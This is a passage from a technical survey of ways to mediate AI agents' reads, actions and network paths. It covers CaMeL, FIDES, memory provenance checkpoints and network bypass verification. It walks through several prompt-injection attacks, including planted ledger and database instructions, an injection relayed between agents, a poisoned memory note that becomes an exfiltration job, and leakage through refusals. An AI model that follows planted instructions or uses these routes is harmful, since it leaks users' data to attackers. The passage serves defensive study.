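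Isolation restrains the agent but not other people or programs that can use the account. For these, the Airlock keeps custody of the account's credentials, and the payment provider accepts instructions only from the Airlock. Before it sends each payment instruction *j*, the Airlock records the maximum amount in its ledger. If *aⱼ* is what the merchant charges, *uⱼ* the limit that the provider has set and *rⱼ* the amount in the ledger, then

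aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

at every moment. Adding up all the instructions shows that total charges can't exceed the ledger's total, and the contract keeps that total within 2,000 euros. To pay up to *q* euros more, the agent only has to prove that the ledger's total plus *q* is at most 2,000.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the Airlock recorded payments only when the receipt arrived, and the ledger stood at 900 euros. If the agent paid 700 and asked to pay another 700 before the first receipt arrived, the ledger would still show 900. The second payment would appear to bring the total to 1,600, but the family would owe 2,300.

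This guarantee is stronger than any test could provide, but it depends on its assumptions. Somebody has to build the isolation, normally as a virtual machine with no network route and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. The provider has to respect its limits. A contract can also omit a requirement, such as matching dates for the flight and the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open how often agents can find the proofs in time, and at what cost. Their theorem allows an agent some direct access if the analysis covers everything the agent could do with it.

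### Cloudflare's and Google's designs

Silverlock puts enforcement points in both the runtime and the network so that one can still work when the other fails. If the agent exploits a bug in the runtime, the network rules still apply, and a mistake in the network rules doesn't give the agent new tools. Both enforcement points depend on the same central record of what the task may do, so Silverlock requires them to refuse requests when that record is unavailable.

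The design also reduces the agent's permissions during a task. Silverlock's example is an agent that fetches a report from a payment processor each night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent may also send requests to a vendor's support service during the task. When the processor's report arrives, the runtime closes the routes to the processor and the support service, and passes the report to the model only after every enforcement point confirms the change.

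One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent tries, but the runtime blocks the call and the network blocks a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary to one fixed channel, but the summary can contain only a status and totals, not free text.

Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, a summary format that allows too much, or a path outside the enforcement points. The design also doesn't yet cover an agent shared by several people with different permissions. The paper reports no measurements, so how much legitimate work the design would block is still unknown.

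*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's successor to BeyondCorp, the zero trust model the company introduced in 2014. BeyondCorp decided whether a person could use an application, while Beyond Zero decides whether to allow each action on each piece of data, whether the request comes through a web page, an API or an MCP server. An agent that avoids one interface and tries another should therefore meet the same check, provided that Google has connected both to the system.

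In one example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but requests a secret strategy document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp allows the request because both the agent and the employee who prompted it have valid identities and permission to read sales reports. Beyond Zero also takes into account that the employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, has recently tried to open unrelated data, and is now asking for a document meant for company-level financial reporting.

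Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection that always applies. Within those rules, an AI system can allow an action, deny it or require a further check, such as the employee touching a security key or a manager approving the request. Requests can't wait long, so Google works out most of the relevant facts in advance, such as which employees are assigned to which customers. It also runs slower analysis to find patterns, such as a person opening 500% more files than colleagues, and can then restrict that person's access. By then the person has already opened some of the files, so the fixed rules have to protect the data that matters most.

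*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that Google's early internal deployments are better at detecting misuse of access, but gives no figures. Silverlock considers the two designs compatible because Cloudflare's limits what an agent can attempt and Google's evaluates each attempt. That seems right, though an outsider can test only the limits.

### What government agencies ask for

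On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In its summary, Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privilege controls, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

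Zuplo, which sells gateways, quotes more specific advice from the guidance, including to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The guidance also describes a confused deputy, in which an agent with too many privileges acts under a trusted identity and leaves logs that look legitimate. As a remedy, it recommends replacing long-lived passwords and giving each agent its own identity. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian agency later added advice to isolate agents and strictly control how systems interact.

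NIST is working on the identity part. Zuplo reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre opened a project in February 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, with a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents.

Neither the guidance nor the NIST project binds most companies, and many still have a lot of work to do. Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 55% of organisations could not isolate AI systems from the wider network and 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products for these problems, so the figures may be too high. Giving agents their own identities does little on its own if an organisation can't isolate them, because an agent that finds an old password can log in as someone else.

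### Broken tools, outages and the choice to fail closed

Denying egress breaks every tool that needs the network, including tools whose developers forgot that they need it. This often affects agents that write software, because they constantly download packages. Permitting a download service fixes that but recreates the route that the models used in OpenAI's incident. An operator can avoid some of the breakage by installing the usual packages before the agent starts. Locking the resource also breaks things. The reporting script will stop working when the company changes the database password, and its owner may be hard to find.

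A gateway that holds every credential is also an especially valuable target. Istio warns that if attackers take over the control software or the egress gateway, "they could violate any policy". It recommends running these parts on separate machines, restricting access to them and monitoring them more closely than the rest, which is feasible because there are few of them. An operator can also limit the damage from a break-in by giving each gateway the credentials for only one or two resources.

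A mandatory gateway can also cause outages. One that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and if it fails closed, everything behind it stops during that time. Google Cloud's recommended setup runs several copies of the egress gateway and adds more as traffic grows. Copies help less if they all depend on one policy store. In SoundGate, each agent run has its own records, so an operator can divide the runs among several independent gates, and a failure stops only the runs on the gate that failed. A gate that keeps its decisions on disk can also restart quickly. Khan's gate reloaded a log of 1.7 million decisions in 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. If the log is damaged in the middle, the gate won't start until somebody repairs the log, because the record that a person had cancelled a run might otherwise be lost.

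The alternative is to fail open, so that work continues unchecked while the gateway is down. Even if that is only nine hours a year, an attacker who can crash the gateway can choose which hours they are. SoundGate fails closed, which is clearly right for payments and emails but less clearly right for a harmless lookup that people need urgently. An operator can choose for each action, letting reads of unimportant data continue under recent decisions and stopping everything that changes or sends something.

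Many companies will also want an emergency account that lets administrators reach the database when the gateway is down. This account is a deliberate bypass path. It is acceptable if the agents can't get the password, every login raises an alarm outside the gateway, and somebody changes the password after each use.

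## Mediating what an agent reads, remembers and passes on

Closing every other route to the staff database controls who can read a salary, but not what happens to it afterwards. An action such as a payment takes effect at one point, so a check there can stop it. But once a permitted read has put a salary into the model's context (the text the model works from), no single check can control every later use, because the model can repeat the salary, round it or let it influence a decision at any later step.

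For example, an agent looks up one engineer's pay to answer a question from human resources, which the rules allow. An hour later, it tells an outside recruiter that the company pays "about 70,000" for such jobs. The message contains no name or attachment, and its figure does not appear in the database. A checkpoint that examines each call separately would allow both calls.

Reads are also dangerous because incoming text may contain planted instructions. Checks on every route into the agent's context therefore have to cover both confidentiality (who may learn the data) and integrity (who could have written or altered it).

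| Route into the context | Who may have written the data | How a check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Employees, customers filling in forms, other programs | The agent's account may read more rows than the person it serves |
| Document search | Anyone who can add a file to the collection | The index may keep passages from files that the person can no longer open |
| Tool result, such as an email or web page | Anyone | The tool is trustworthy but the content is not |
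| Memory | The agent, summarising what it once read | The note no longer shows where its contents came from |
| Another agent | That agent, and everybody whose text it has read | The receiving agent treats the message as its user's request |

### Reading with the user's authority

Many databases can enforce row-level rules, which are conditions that the database adds to every query so that each person receives only certain rows. An agent can defeat such a rule without breaking it, as in this hypothetical case:

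1. A team leader may see the pay of the eight people in her team. When she uses the staff application, the database knows who she is and returns eight rows.
2. The company adds an assistant agent for all employees. Because it serves everybody, it connects through a service account that can read every row.
3. The team leader asks the agent who earns the most in finance.
4. The agent sends a query, and the database checks the service account's authority and returns the finance salaries.

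The log shows a permitted read, and the agent has become another confused deputy. The company could instruct the model to discuss only the user's own team, but a persistent user might get it to ignore that instruction.

A better solution is to run the query with the team leader's authority, so that the row-level rule applies to her as before. The gateway should take her identity from her login, never from arguments the model supplies. If the lookup tool had a field for the name of the person asking, she could get the model to fill in someone else's name.

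The blog post *AI Agents Security* recommends treating an agent as an outsider with the same access as the user it represents, even if the company built it. In an online shop, the agent could read the customer's own invoices and search the catalogue. It could learn whether a product is in stock but not how many are left, and it could change things only through the shop's normal interface, with the usual validation and records. A customer who persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's orders would then get no more access than by editing the customer number in a web address.

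Document search needs the same treatment. A search service usually builds its index with an account that can open every file, so before it passes results to the model, it has to remove passages the user is not allowed to read. It should also use current permissions, because those stored in the index can be out of date. Stored permissions are another case of the remembered results that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

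Commenters on the post pointed out that other customers' reviews can contain planted instructions, which the agent would follow with the user's own rights. The post's author replied that the harm stays within what that user could do. That is a fair answer for a shop, but limiting an agent to the access of a human resources officer who is allowed to read every salary hardly limits it, so the company also needs a check on where the data goes.

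### Labels that travel with the data

A system can label each piece of data when a tool reads it and check the label before the data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for integrity, either trusted or untrusted, and one for confidentiality, which lists the people who may read the data.

Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If one email may go to Ana, Ben and Cara, and another to Ben, Cara and Dev, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cara. If either email is untrusted, so is the summary. Costa and colleagues then apply two basic rules to tool calls:

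- A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
- Data may go only to people on its list of readers.

The remark to the recruiter would fail the second rule, because it inherits the label of the engineer's record, which the recruiter is not allowed to read.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the model's context influenced an answer, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Under that assumption, once the agent reads a single untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks every consequential action.

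The programmer Simon Willison had proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a way around this in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a named slot, such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can have the contents of that slot displayed or sent, but it never receives them. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, combine this pattern with labels.

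### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, makes the privileged model write its whole plan before anything untrusted arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them.
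3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step, because the plan was complete before the system read the channel. But the attacker may be able to make the quarantined model extract the wrong address. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

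A policy that permits messages only to addresses from trusted sources would stop this attack, but it would also block the legitimate version of the task, because Bob's real address came from the same channel.

Writing the plan first has other drawbacks. The model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers have to document it. Tool results can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but they cannot add a new one. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list. In the tests of Kairos, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but cut the share of tasks solved by more than half.

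CaMeL also needs more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task on the AgentDojo benchmark. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the delay can exceed ten seconds when the quarantined model processes ten emails. In internal tests, reusing plans for common requests and extracting data with ordinary code cut time and tokens by up to half.

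### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. It hides data from the model only when the data would lower the trust level of the context. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
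2. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, which inherits the label of the emails.
3. The model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable.
4. FIDES checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient depended only on the user's request, so the call may proceed. FIDES then inserts the summary.

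An email containing the instruction "forward this mailbox to me" never reaches the model that chooses the tools, but it could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return a blank one. An operator can prevent that by requiring the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent could not send summaries of outside emails.

Some tasks require the agent to react to what it reads, such as creating a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES lets the model send a yes-or-no question to the quarantined model and read the answer. The one-bit answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can let a consequential action use it. The model can also read a variable's full contents, but the model's context then counts as untrusted.

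Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with none when the rules were in force. When FIDES used hidden variables but no rules, 21 attacks succeeded because the model sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when nobody attacked.

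| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovers much of the performance lost to the rules, except in travel, where most of the tools could run in an untrusted context anyway. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Others came from GPT-4o mishandling variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

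The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, which an operator who doesn't know the attacks in advance could not do. Their labels also track only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves from one place to another. If an agent messages a colleague only when a secret record meets some condition, the message's arrival can reveal that the condition was met, even if the message contains no secret data. Preventing such leaks completely would require blocking nearly every public action after the agent reads a secret.

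FIDES can be much more expensive than CaMeL because it calls the model again after every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported costs of USD 5.40 for CaMeL and USD 76.07 for FIDES on 17 tasks in which agents operated a computer through its screen.

### Fewer approvals, and plans checked in advance

Much of the work in 2026 has extended these two designs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to FIDES. An ordinary agent usually asks a person to approve each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule. The benchmarks did not account for this difference and counted every blocked call as a failure.

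The Prudentia agent is FIDES with a model that is given the labels and rules, so it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, it must explain why it needs to. It can also ask the user to endorse the data rather than approve each action. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

With the model o3-mini, Prudentia solved 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it solved slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when people could help (73.2% against 75.7%), but it needed 19.2 approvals in total, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people always approve legitimate requests and refuse attacks. Endorsement makes that assumption riskier, since a person who endorses a poisoned email has approved everything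 the agent then does because of it.

CaMeL's plans are programs, so software can check them before they run. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns a plan into a graph of its possible steps and searches it for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from disconnecting a computer from the network before the response team approves. If CaMeLoT finds such a path, it describes the path to the model, which can then repair the plan before any tool runs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a document, can't be checked until the plan runs. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

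### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail between agents even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

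1. The database agent returned the records. Its plan was already fixed, so the instruction had no effect on it.
2. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise the records. Its plan did not change either.
3. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, which still contained the instruction, into a request that began "Send this summary to Julie via Slack".
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan that also emailed the outside address.

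The data was untrusted in two agents and became trusted when it reached the third. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool has this weakness, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result into the next request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Agents must pass such data as variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks per model in each configuration on a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents.

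| Model | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. Nobody adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, so its zeros do not show that it is immune. The tests also ran without data policies, so they show that attackers could not change the agents' plans but do not rule out data leaking through a valid plan.

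CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL seem to reduce task success less as models improve. On a second benchmark, in which four specialist agents work for a coordinator, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two.

### What a refusal gives away

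Labels follow data that a tool has returned, so they don't cover what an agent learns from a refused call. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, gives the example of an agent that follows a planted instruction to read a system's password file. The policy layer refuses the call. If the reason given is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and, as the planted instruction directs, emails that fact to the attacker. The email contains no data that a tool returned, so it carries no suspicious label.

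In the staff database, a refusal to open an employee's disciplinary record could confirm that the record exists. An attacker can also have the agent try many resources and work out from the refusals which ones the company protects. Detailed refusals make this easier. For example, the rule that MCP servers should name a missing permission helps attackers as well as honest clients.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM, unrelated to Errico's AARM) is a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. It records the session as a graph of calls, returned data and refused calls. Before each call, it traces the inputs back to their origins and refuses the call if any origin is below a set trust level. It can label the fields of one record separately, so an agent could use a contact's verified name but not an email address that an outsider supplied.

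When ARM refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call. Nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model, so ARM treats the next call as influenced and refuses it too. In the example, this stops the email about the password file.

ARM blocked three attacks that a simpler check of the session's history missed, and took less than a millisecond per decision. The evidence is thin, because Chinaei wrote each scenario to isolate one of ARM's features and ran them without a language model. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block harmless calls and miss an agent that waits several steps before passing on what it learned. The false alarms could be frequent, since the coding agents in the *Permission Denied* trials met repeated refusals, and blocking the next call after each one would stop a lot of legitimate work. Operators can reduce what refusals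 reveal with less disruption by giving the same answer for a forbidden record as for one that doesn't exist.

### Memory and the ten checkpoints

Everything so far happens within one session, but many agents keep notes between sessions. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, trace an attack on the agent program OpenClaw in which the attacker is long gone when the harm occurs:

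1. The attacker emails the agent's owner a tip about a "daily health check", including a web address that the attacker controls.
2. The agent summarises the email in its memory, address included.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.
5. The scheduler runs the job every day without involving the agent.

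OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, and the owner asked for this one. The program wraps outside text in a security warning, but the warning is only more text for the model to read. When Maloyan and Namiot gave a leading model the warning, the note and the owner's request, the model created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials.

Their defence records the source of everything that enters the agent, and a program outside the model enforces the result at ten checkpoints. They have built five of them. (A skill, in the table, is a package of instructions or code that an agent can add to itself.)

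| Checkpoint | What it does | Built |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incoming message | Records the verified source | Yes |
| 2. Writing to memory | Gives the note the labels of everything that contributed to it | Yes |
| 3. Reading from memory | Adds the note's labels to the next decision | Yes |
| 4. Creating or changing a skill, plugin or tool server | Passes on the labels | No |
| 5. Loading one of these | Registers its description and contents as sources | No |
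| 6. Composing a tool call | Labels the model's own text, then allows or denies | Yes |
| 7. Running a shell command | Allows or denies | No |
| 8. Writing a file outside the scratch folder | Allows or denies | No |
| 9. Changing a scheduled job | Allows or denies | Yes |
| 10. Sending a message or network traffic | Allows or denies | No |

An action goes ahead only if every source that contributed to it is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. The owner approves it on a separate device that the model cannot control, and each approval works once. In the example, the note still has the email's label, so checkpoint 9 denies the job until the owner approves it, including its web address.

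Data without a label counts as untrusted, so a labelling error leads to a refusal instead of a leak. The model cannot remove a label by rewording the text, because its output inherits the labels of everything in its context. As a result, one untrusted email makes every later consequential action in the session need approval. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding the email. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet measured how much ordinary work these approval requests would interrupt.

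Maloyan and Namiot prove that the rule holds under seven assumptions, one of which is that every read and write passes a checkpoint. A skill that calls the operating system directly bypasses every checkpoint, so they consider a sandbox around the whole agent mandatory. An owner may also approve a long request without noticing the one bad address in it, and an attacker who takes over the approving device can approve anything.

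The design tracks who influenced an action but not who may read the data, so it would not stop the remark to the recruiter. The five working checkpoints have passed tests on the route from email to scheduled job, but the tests used stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw, and nobody has deployed the checkpoints. Shell commands and outgoing traffic, two obvious routes for an attacker to try next, still have no checkpoint.

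## Checking that no unmediated path is left

Maloyan and Namiot's proof holds only if every read and write passes a checkpoint, and most of the other guarantees so far depend on a similar condition. To confirm that the condition holds, somebody has to list the paths and search them for a bypass. An operator can't confirm it by watching the system work, because a bypass path that nobody has used leaves no trace.

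### A search on six nodes

Suppose the company draws the graph for its staff database. An employee's laptop and an AI agent are the subjects. Both can send requests to the gateway, which can query the database, and both can open folders on a file server. A backup server logs in to the database every night to copy it. The company trusts the backup server with salaries, so it doesn't count it as a subject. That makes six nodes and six links. The search for a bypass path is short:

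1. Delete the gateway and its three links.
2. Mark one subject as reached.
3. Mark every node that a reached node has a link to, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
4. If the search has marked the database, a bypass path exists. Otherwise, start again from the next subject.

A search from the agent marks the file server and stops. A search from the laptop gives the same result, so the company concludes that mediation is complete.

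Then somebody remembers that the file server can start jobs on the backup server, which lets staff restore lost files without calling an administrator. The table shows the search from the agent before and after the company adds this seventh link.

| Round | Newly reached, six links | Newly reached, seven links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File server | File server |
| 2 | Nothing | Backup server |
| 3 | | Staff database |

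The agent can have a backup job copy the salary table into a folder the agent can open. The network did not change between the two searches, so this link already existed during the first one, and the first answer was wrong.

Searching backwards from the database might have exposed the mistake sooner. With the gateway deleted, the backward search on the first graph reaches the backup server, and the obvious next step is to check who can send it commands.

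The search follows each link at most once, so a computer can handle a graph with millions of links. But a single arrow is often too crude to represent a link. For example, a firewall between the file server and the backup server may pass some packets and drop others, so the path exists only for certain packets.

### Following every possible packet

The addresses, port numbers and protocol number of an ordinary packet take up 104 bits, which allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, too many to test one by one. In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) therefore follow whole sets of packets through a model of the network. They treat a header as a plain string of bits and write a set of headers as a pattern in which x stands for either 0 or 1. Two patterns overlap unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1, so 11000xxx and xx00010x share the headers 1100010x.

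Each router, firewall or other device becomes a function T. It takes a pattern h that arrives at port p and returns the patterns that leave, each with its exit port:

T(h, p) = {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

If the device drops the packets, the set is empty. Another function, Γ, moves a pattern along a link to the port at the other end. The headers that can travel from one machine to another along a path of n devices are Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …))), and the full answer is the union of these sets over all paths.

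Kazemian and colleagues work through an example with headers of eight bits:

1. The first machine can send anything, so the search starts with xxxxxxxx.
2. A router forwards only 1001xxxx and 0011xxxx.
3. A firewall passes only headers that end in 10, which leaves 1001xx10 and 0011xx10.
4. A second router sends 10010x10 straight to the last switch and 10011x10 to a device that rewrites addresses. The other pattern goes no further.
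5. The rewriting device changes the first three bits from 100 to 010, so 10011x10 becomes 01011x10.
6. The second machine can receive 10010x10 and 01011x10.

Running the functions backwards gives the headers that the first machine has to send. They match the pattern 1001xx10, which covers four of the 256 possible headers. To look for a bypass, an operator can delete the firewall from the model and trace again. Any packets that still arrive have a path around the firewall, and the patterns describe exactly which headers those packets can have.

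Kazemian and colleagues ran their software, Hassel, on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. Building the model took 151 seconds on a laptop. Checking what could pass between two parts of the network then took 13 seconds, and searching for loops from 30 ports took 560 seconds. Hassel found packets that would circle between two VLANs until they reached their hop limit. Each VLAN had its own loop protection, but the interaction between the two allowed the loop. A bypass can also arise from the interaction of devices that each work correctly.

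Hassel reads its tables from ordinary Cisco devices, so it can cover the old switches in a partly upgraded network. But it works on snapshots, so it misses a bypass that opens and closes between two of them.

### Checking a rule before it takes effect

VeriFlow sits between the controller and the switches and checks each new rule before a switch receives it. Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013), in *VeriFlow*, made this fast enough by checking only the packets that the rule could affect, in three steps:

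1. Sort the affected packets into classes, so that every device treats all the packets in a class alike. Suppose a switch has a rule for addresses that begin with 11.1, and the controller adds one for all addresses that begin with 11. This gives three classes: the addresses below 11.1, those in it and those above it. Addresses that begin with 12 need no check.
2. For each class, draw a graph of where each device sends those packets.
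3. Search each graph for violations, such as a loop or a path that misses the firewall.

If VeriFlow finds a violation, it can discard the rule or install it and alert the operator. An operator might have it block a rule that opens a bypass but only raise an alarm for one that loses packets.

Khurshid and colleagues replayed 90,000 routing updates in a simulated network of 172 routers. The average check took 0.38 milliseconds, and 97.8% of checks took less than 1 millisecond. They also tested a form of waypoint enforcement on the Stanford data by checking whether all traffic passed through one of two gateway routers. This check took about 68 milliseconds for each starting point.

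Link failures are harder to check, because one failure can reroute thousands of packet classes at once. These checks took 1.15 seconds on average and 4.05 seconds at most. VeriFlow can't block a link failure, so any bypass that the new routes create stays open at least until the check finishes.

VeriFlow needs a complete view of the network, which it gets largely from the controller's messages. In a partly upgraded network, that view omits any old switch that takes no rules from the controller, unless somebody supplies the switch's tables. VeriFlow can also raise false alarms while the controller is halfway through installing a group of related rules. Khurshid and colleagues suggest combining it with staged updates, such as those of Reitblatt and colleagues, so that it checks only the consistent stages.

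At the same time as VeriFlow, Kazemian, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis*, adapted the snapshot method to keep up with changes. The original Python version of Hassel is no longer maintained, according to *Hassel-Public*. Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, in *Delta-net*, aimed for checks that take milliseconds and raise no false alarms. They note that most fast checkers rely on the fact that a typical change affects little of the network, that many packets share the same behaviour, or both. An AI agent that operates a network would need fast checks to follow the 2026 survey's advice to test every stage of a change.

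### Security checks inside the Linux kernel

In an operating system, the paths to check run through the code. The Linux Security Modules framework places hooks in the kernel, which are calls to a security module that can deny a sensitive operation before the kernel performs it. The developers put the hooks deep in the kernel, rather than at the system call boundary that every request crosses, so that nobody can swap the object between the check and its use. This made complete mediation much harder to verify. Linux 2.4.16, with the framework added, had 216 hooks spread through its code.

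Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned the question into one about types, the labels by which a compiler tells a number from a piece of text. They chose 12 kinds of kernel object that need protection, such as files and sockets, and proceeded as follows:

1. Label each variable that holds such an object "unchecked" where a function declares it.
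2. Where a function reads or changes the object, require a "checked" one as its input.
3. Change the label to "checked" after a hook has approved the object.
4. Have CQUAL, a program that checks types, follow the calls between functions and report every route by which an unchecked object arrives where the code requires a checked one.

The kernel has too many such variables to label by hand, so a modified compiler and a set of scripts did most of the labeling. CQUAL ignores the order of statements within a function, so functions that contain a hook needed separate checks.

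The analysis found an exploitable hole. A program refers to an open file by a number. In one system call, the kernel looked up the file under that number, called the hook to check permission, and then passed the number to another function, which looked up the file again. A program could make the number point to a different file between the two lookups, and the kernel would act on a file that no hook had approved. The developers fixed this in a later version.

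Static analysis covers paths that tests miss, but it also reports paths that can never occur, which someone then has to rule out. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) instead recorded the kernel's operations and hook calls while it ran. Most hooks were placed correctly, so an operation whose checks differed from the usual pattern probably indicated an error. The researchers found five significant anomalies, four of which were bugs. The method covers only the code that the test programs run.

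*Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, 2002) reports that the two tools together led developers to add or revise five hooks. Both tools depend on the list of 12 kinds of object, so if the kernel reaches sensitive data some other way, neither will detect it.

### From 123 paths to 59

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway for tool calls built into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. A safety library inside the agent's own program is easy to defeat, because the agent can leave it out, replace its functions or change its verdict afterwards. In Anima OS, agents run in a sandbox and can act only through functions that the kernel provides.

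The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system were mediated. Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision, after a rebuilt test program listed every path again and found 59, of which 43 went through the gateway.

| Kind of path | Total | Checked by the gateway | Only reads descriptions | Touches no protected resource | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
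| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Of the 16 unmediated paths, ten don't need a check because they only look up information, such as the list of tools, or use nothing protected. The other six are gaps in mediation. These are the system calls put, fetch, kv_set, kv_get, send_msg and recv_msg, which appear to store and retrieve data and pass messages. Son plans to route them through the gateway at a later milestone, and until then claims complete mediation only for the functions and the MCP tools.

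The six named calls are more useful to an operator than either "100%" or 43 out of 59, because they show what to close. The count still has limits, since for the MCP tools the test program only requested the gateway's verdict on a trial call, without running the tool. This shows that the gateway can return a verdict for every tool, but not that every real call must reach it. For that, Son relies on the structure of the code, which lets sandboxed agents call only the gated version of the function that runs tools. The argument also depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw and on the compiler behind the sandbox confining agents correctly, though researchers have found bugs in that compiler before.

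A mediated call can still get the wrong verdict. In Son's own test of 101 calls, the gateway let through 7 of 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones.

### Finding unwrapped tools in the code

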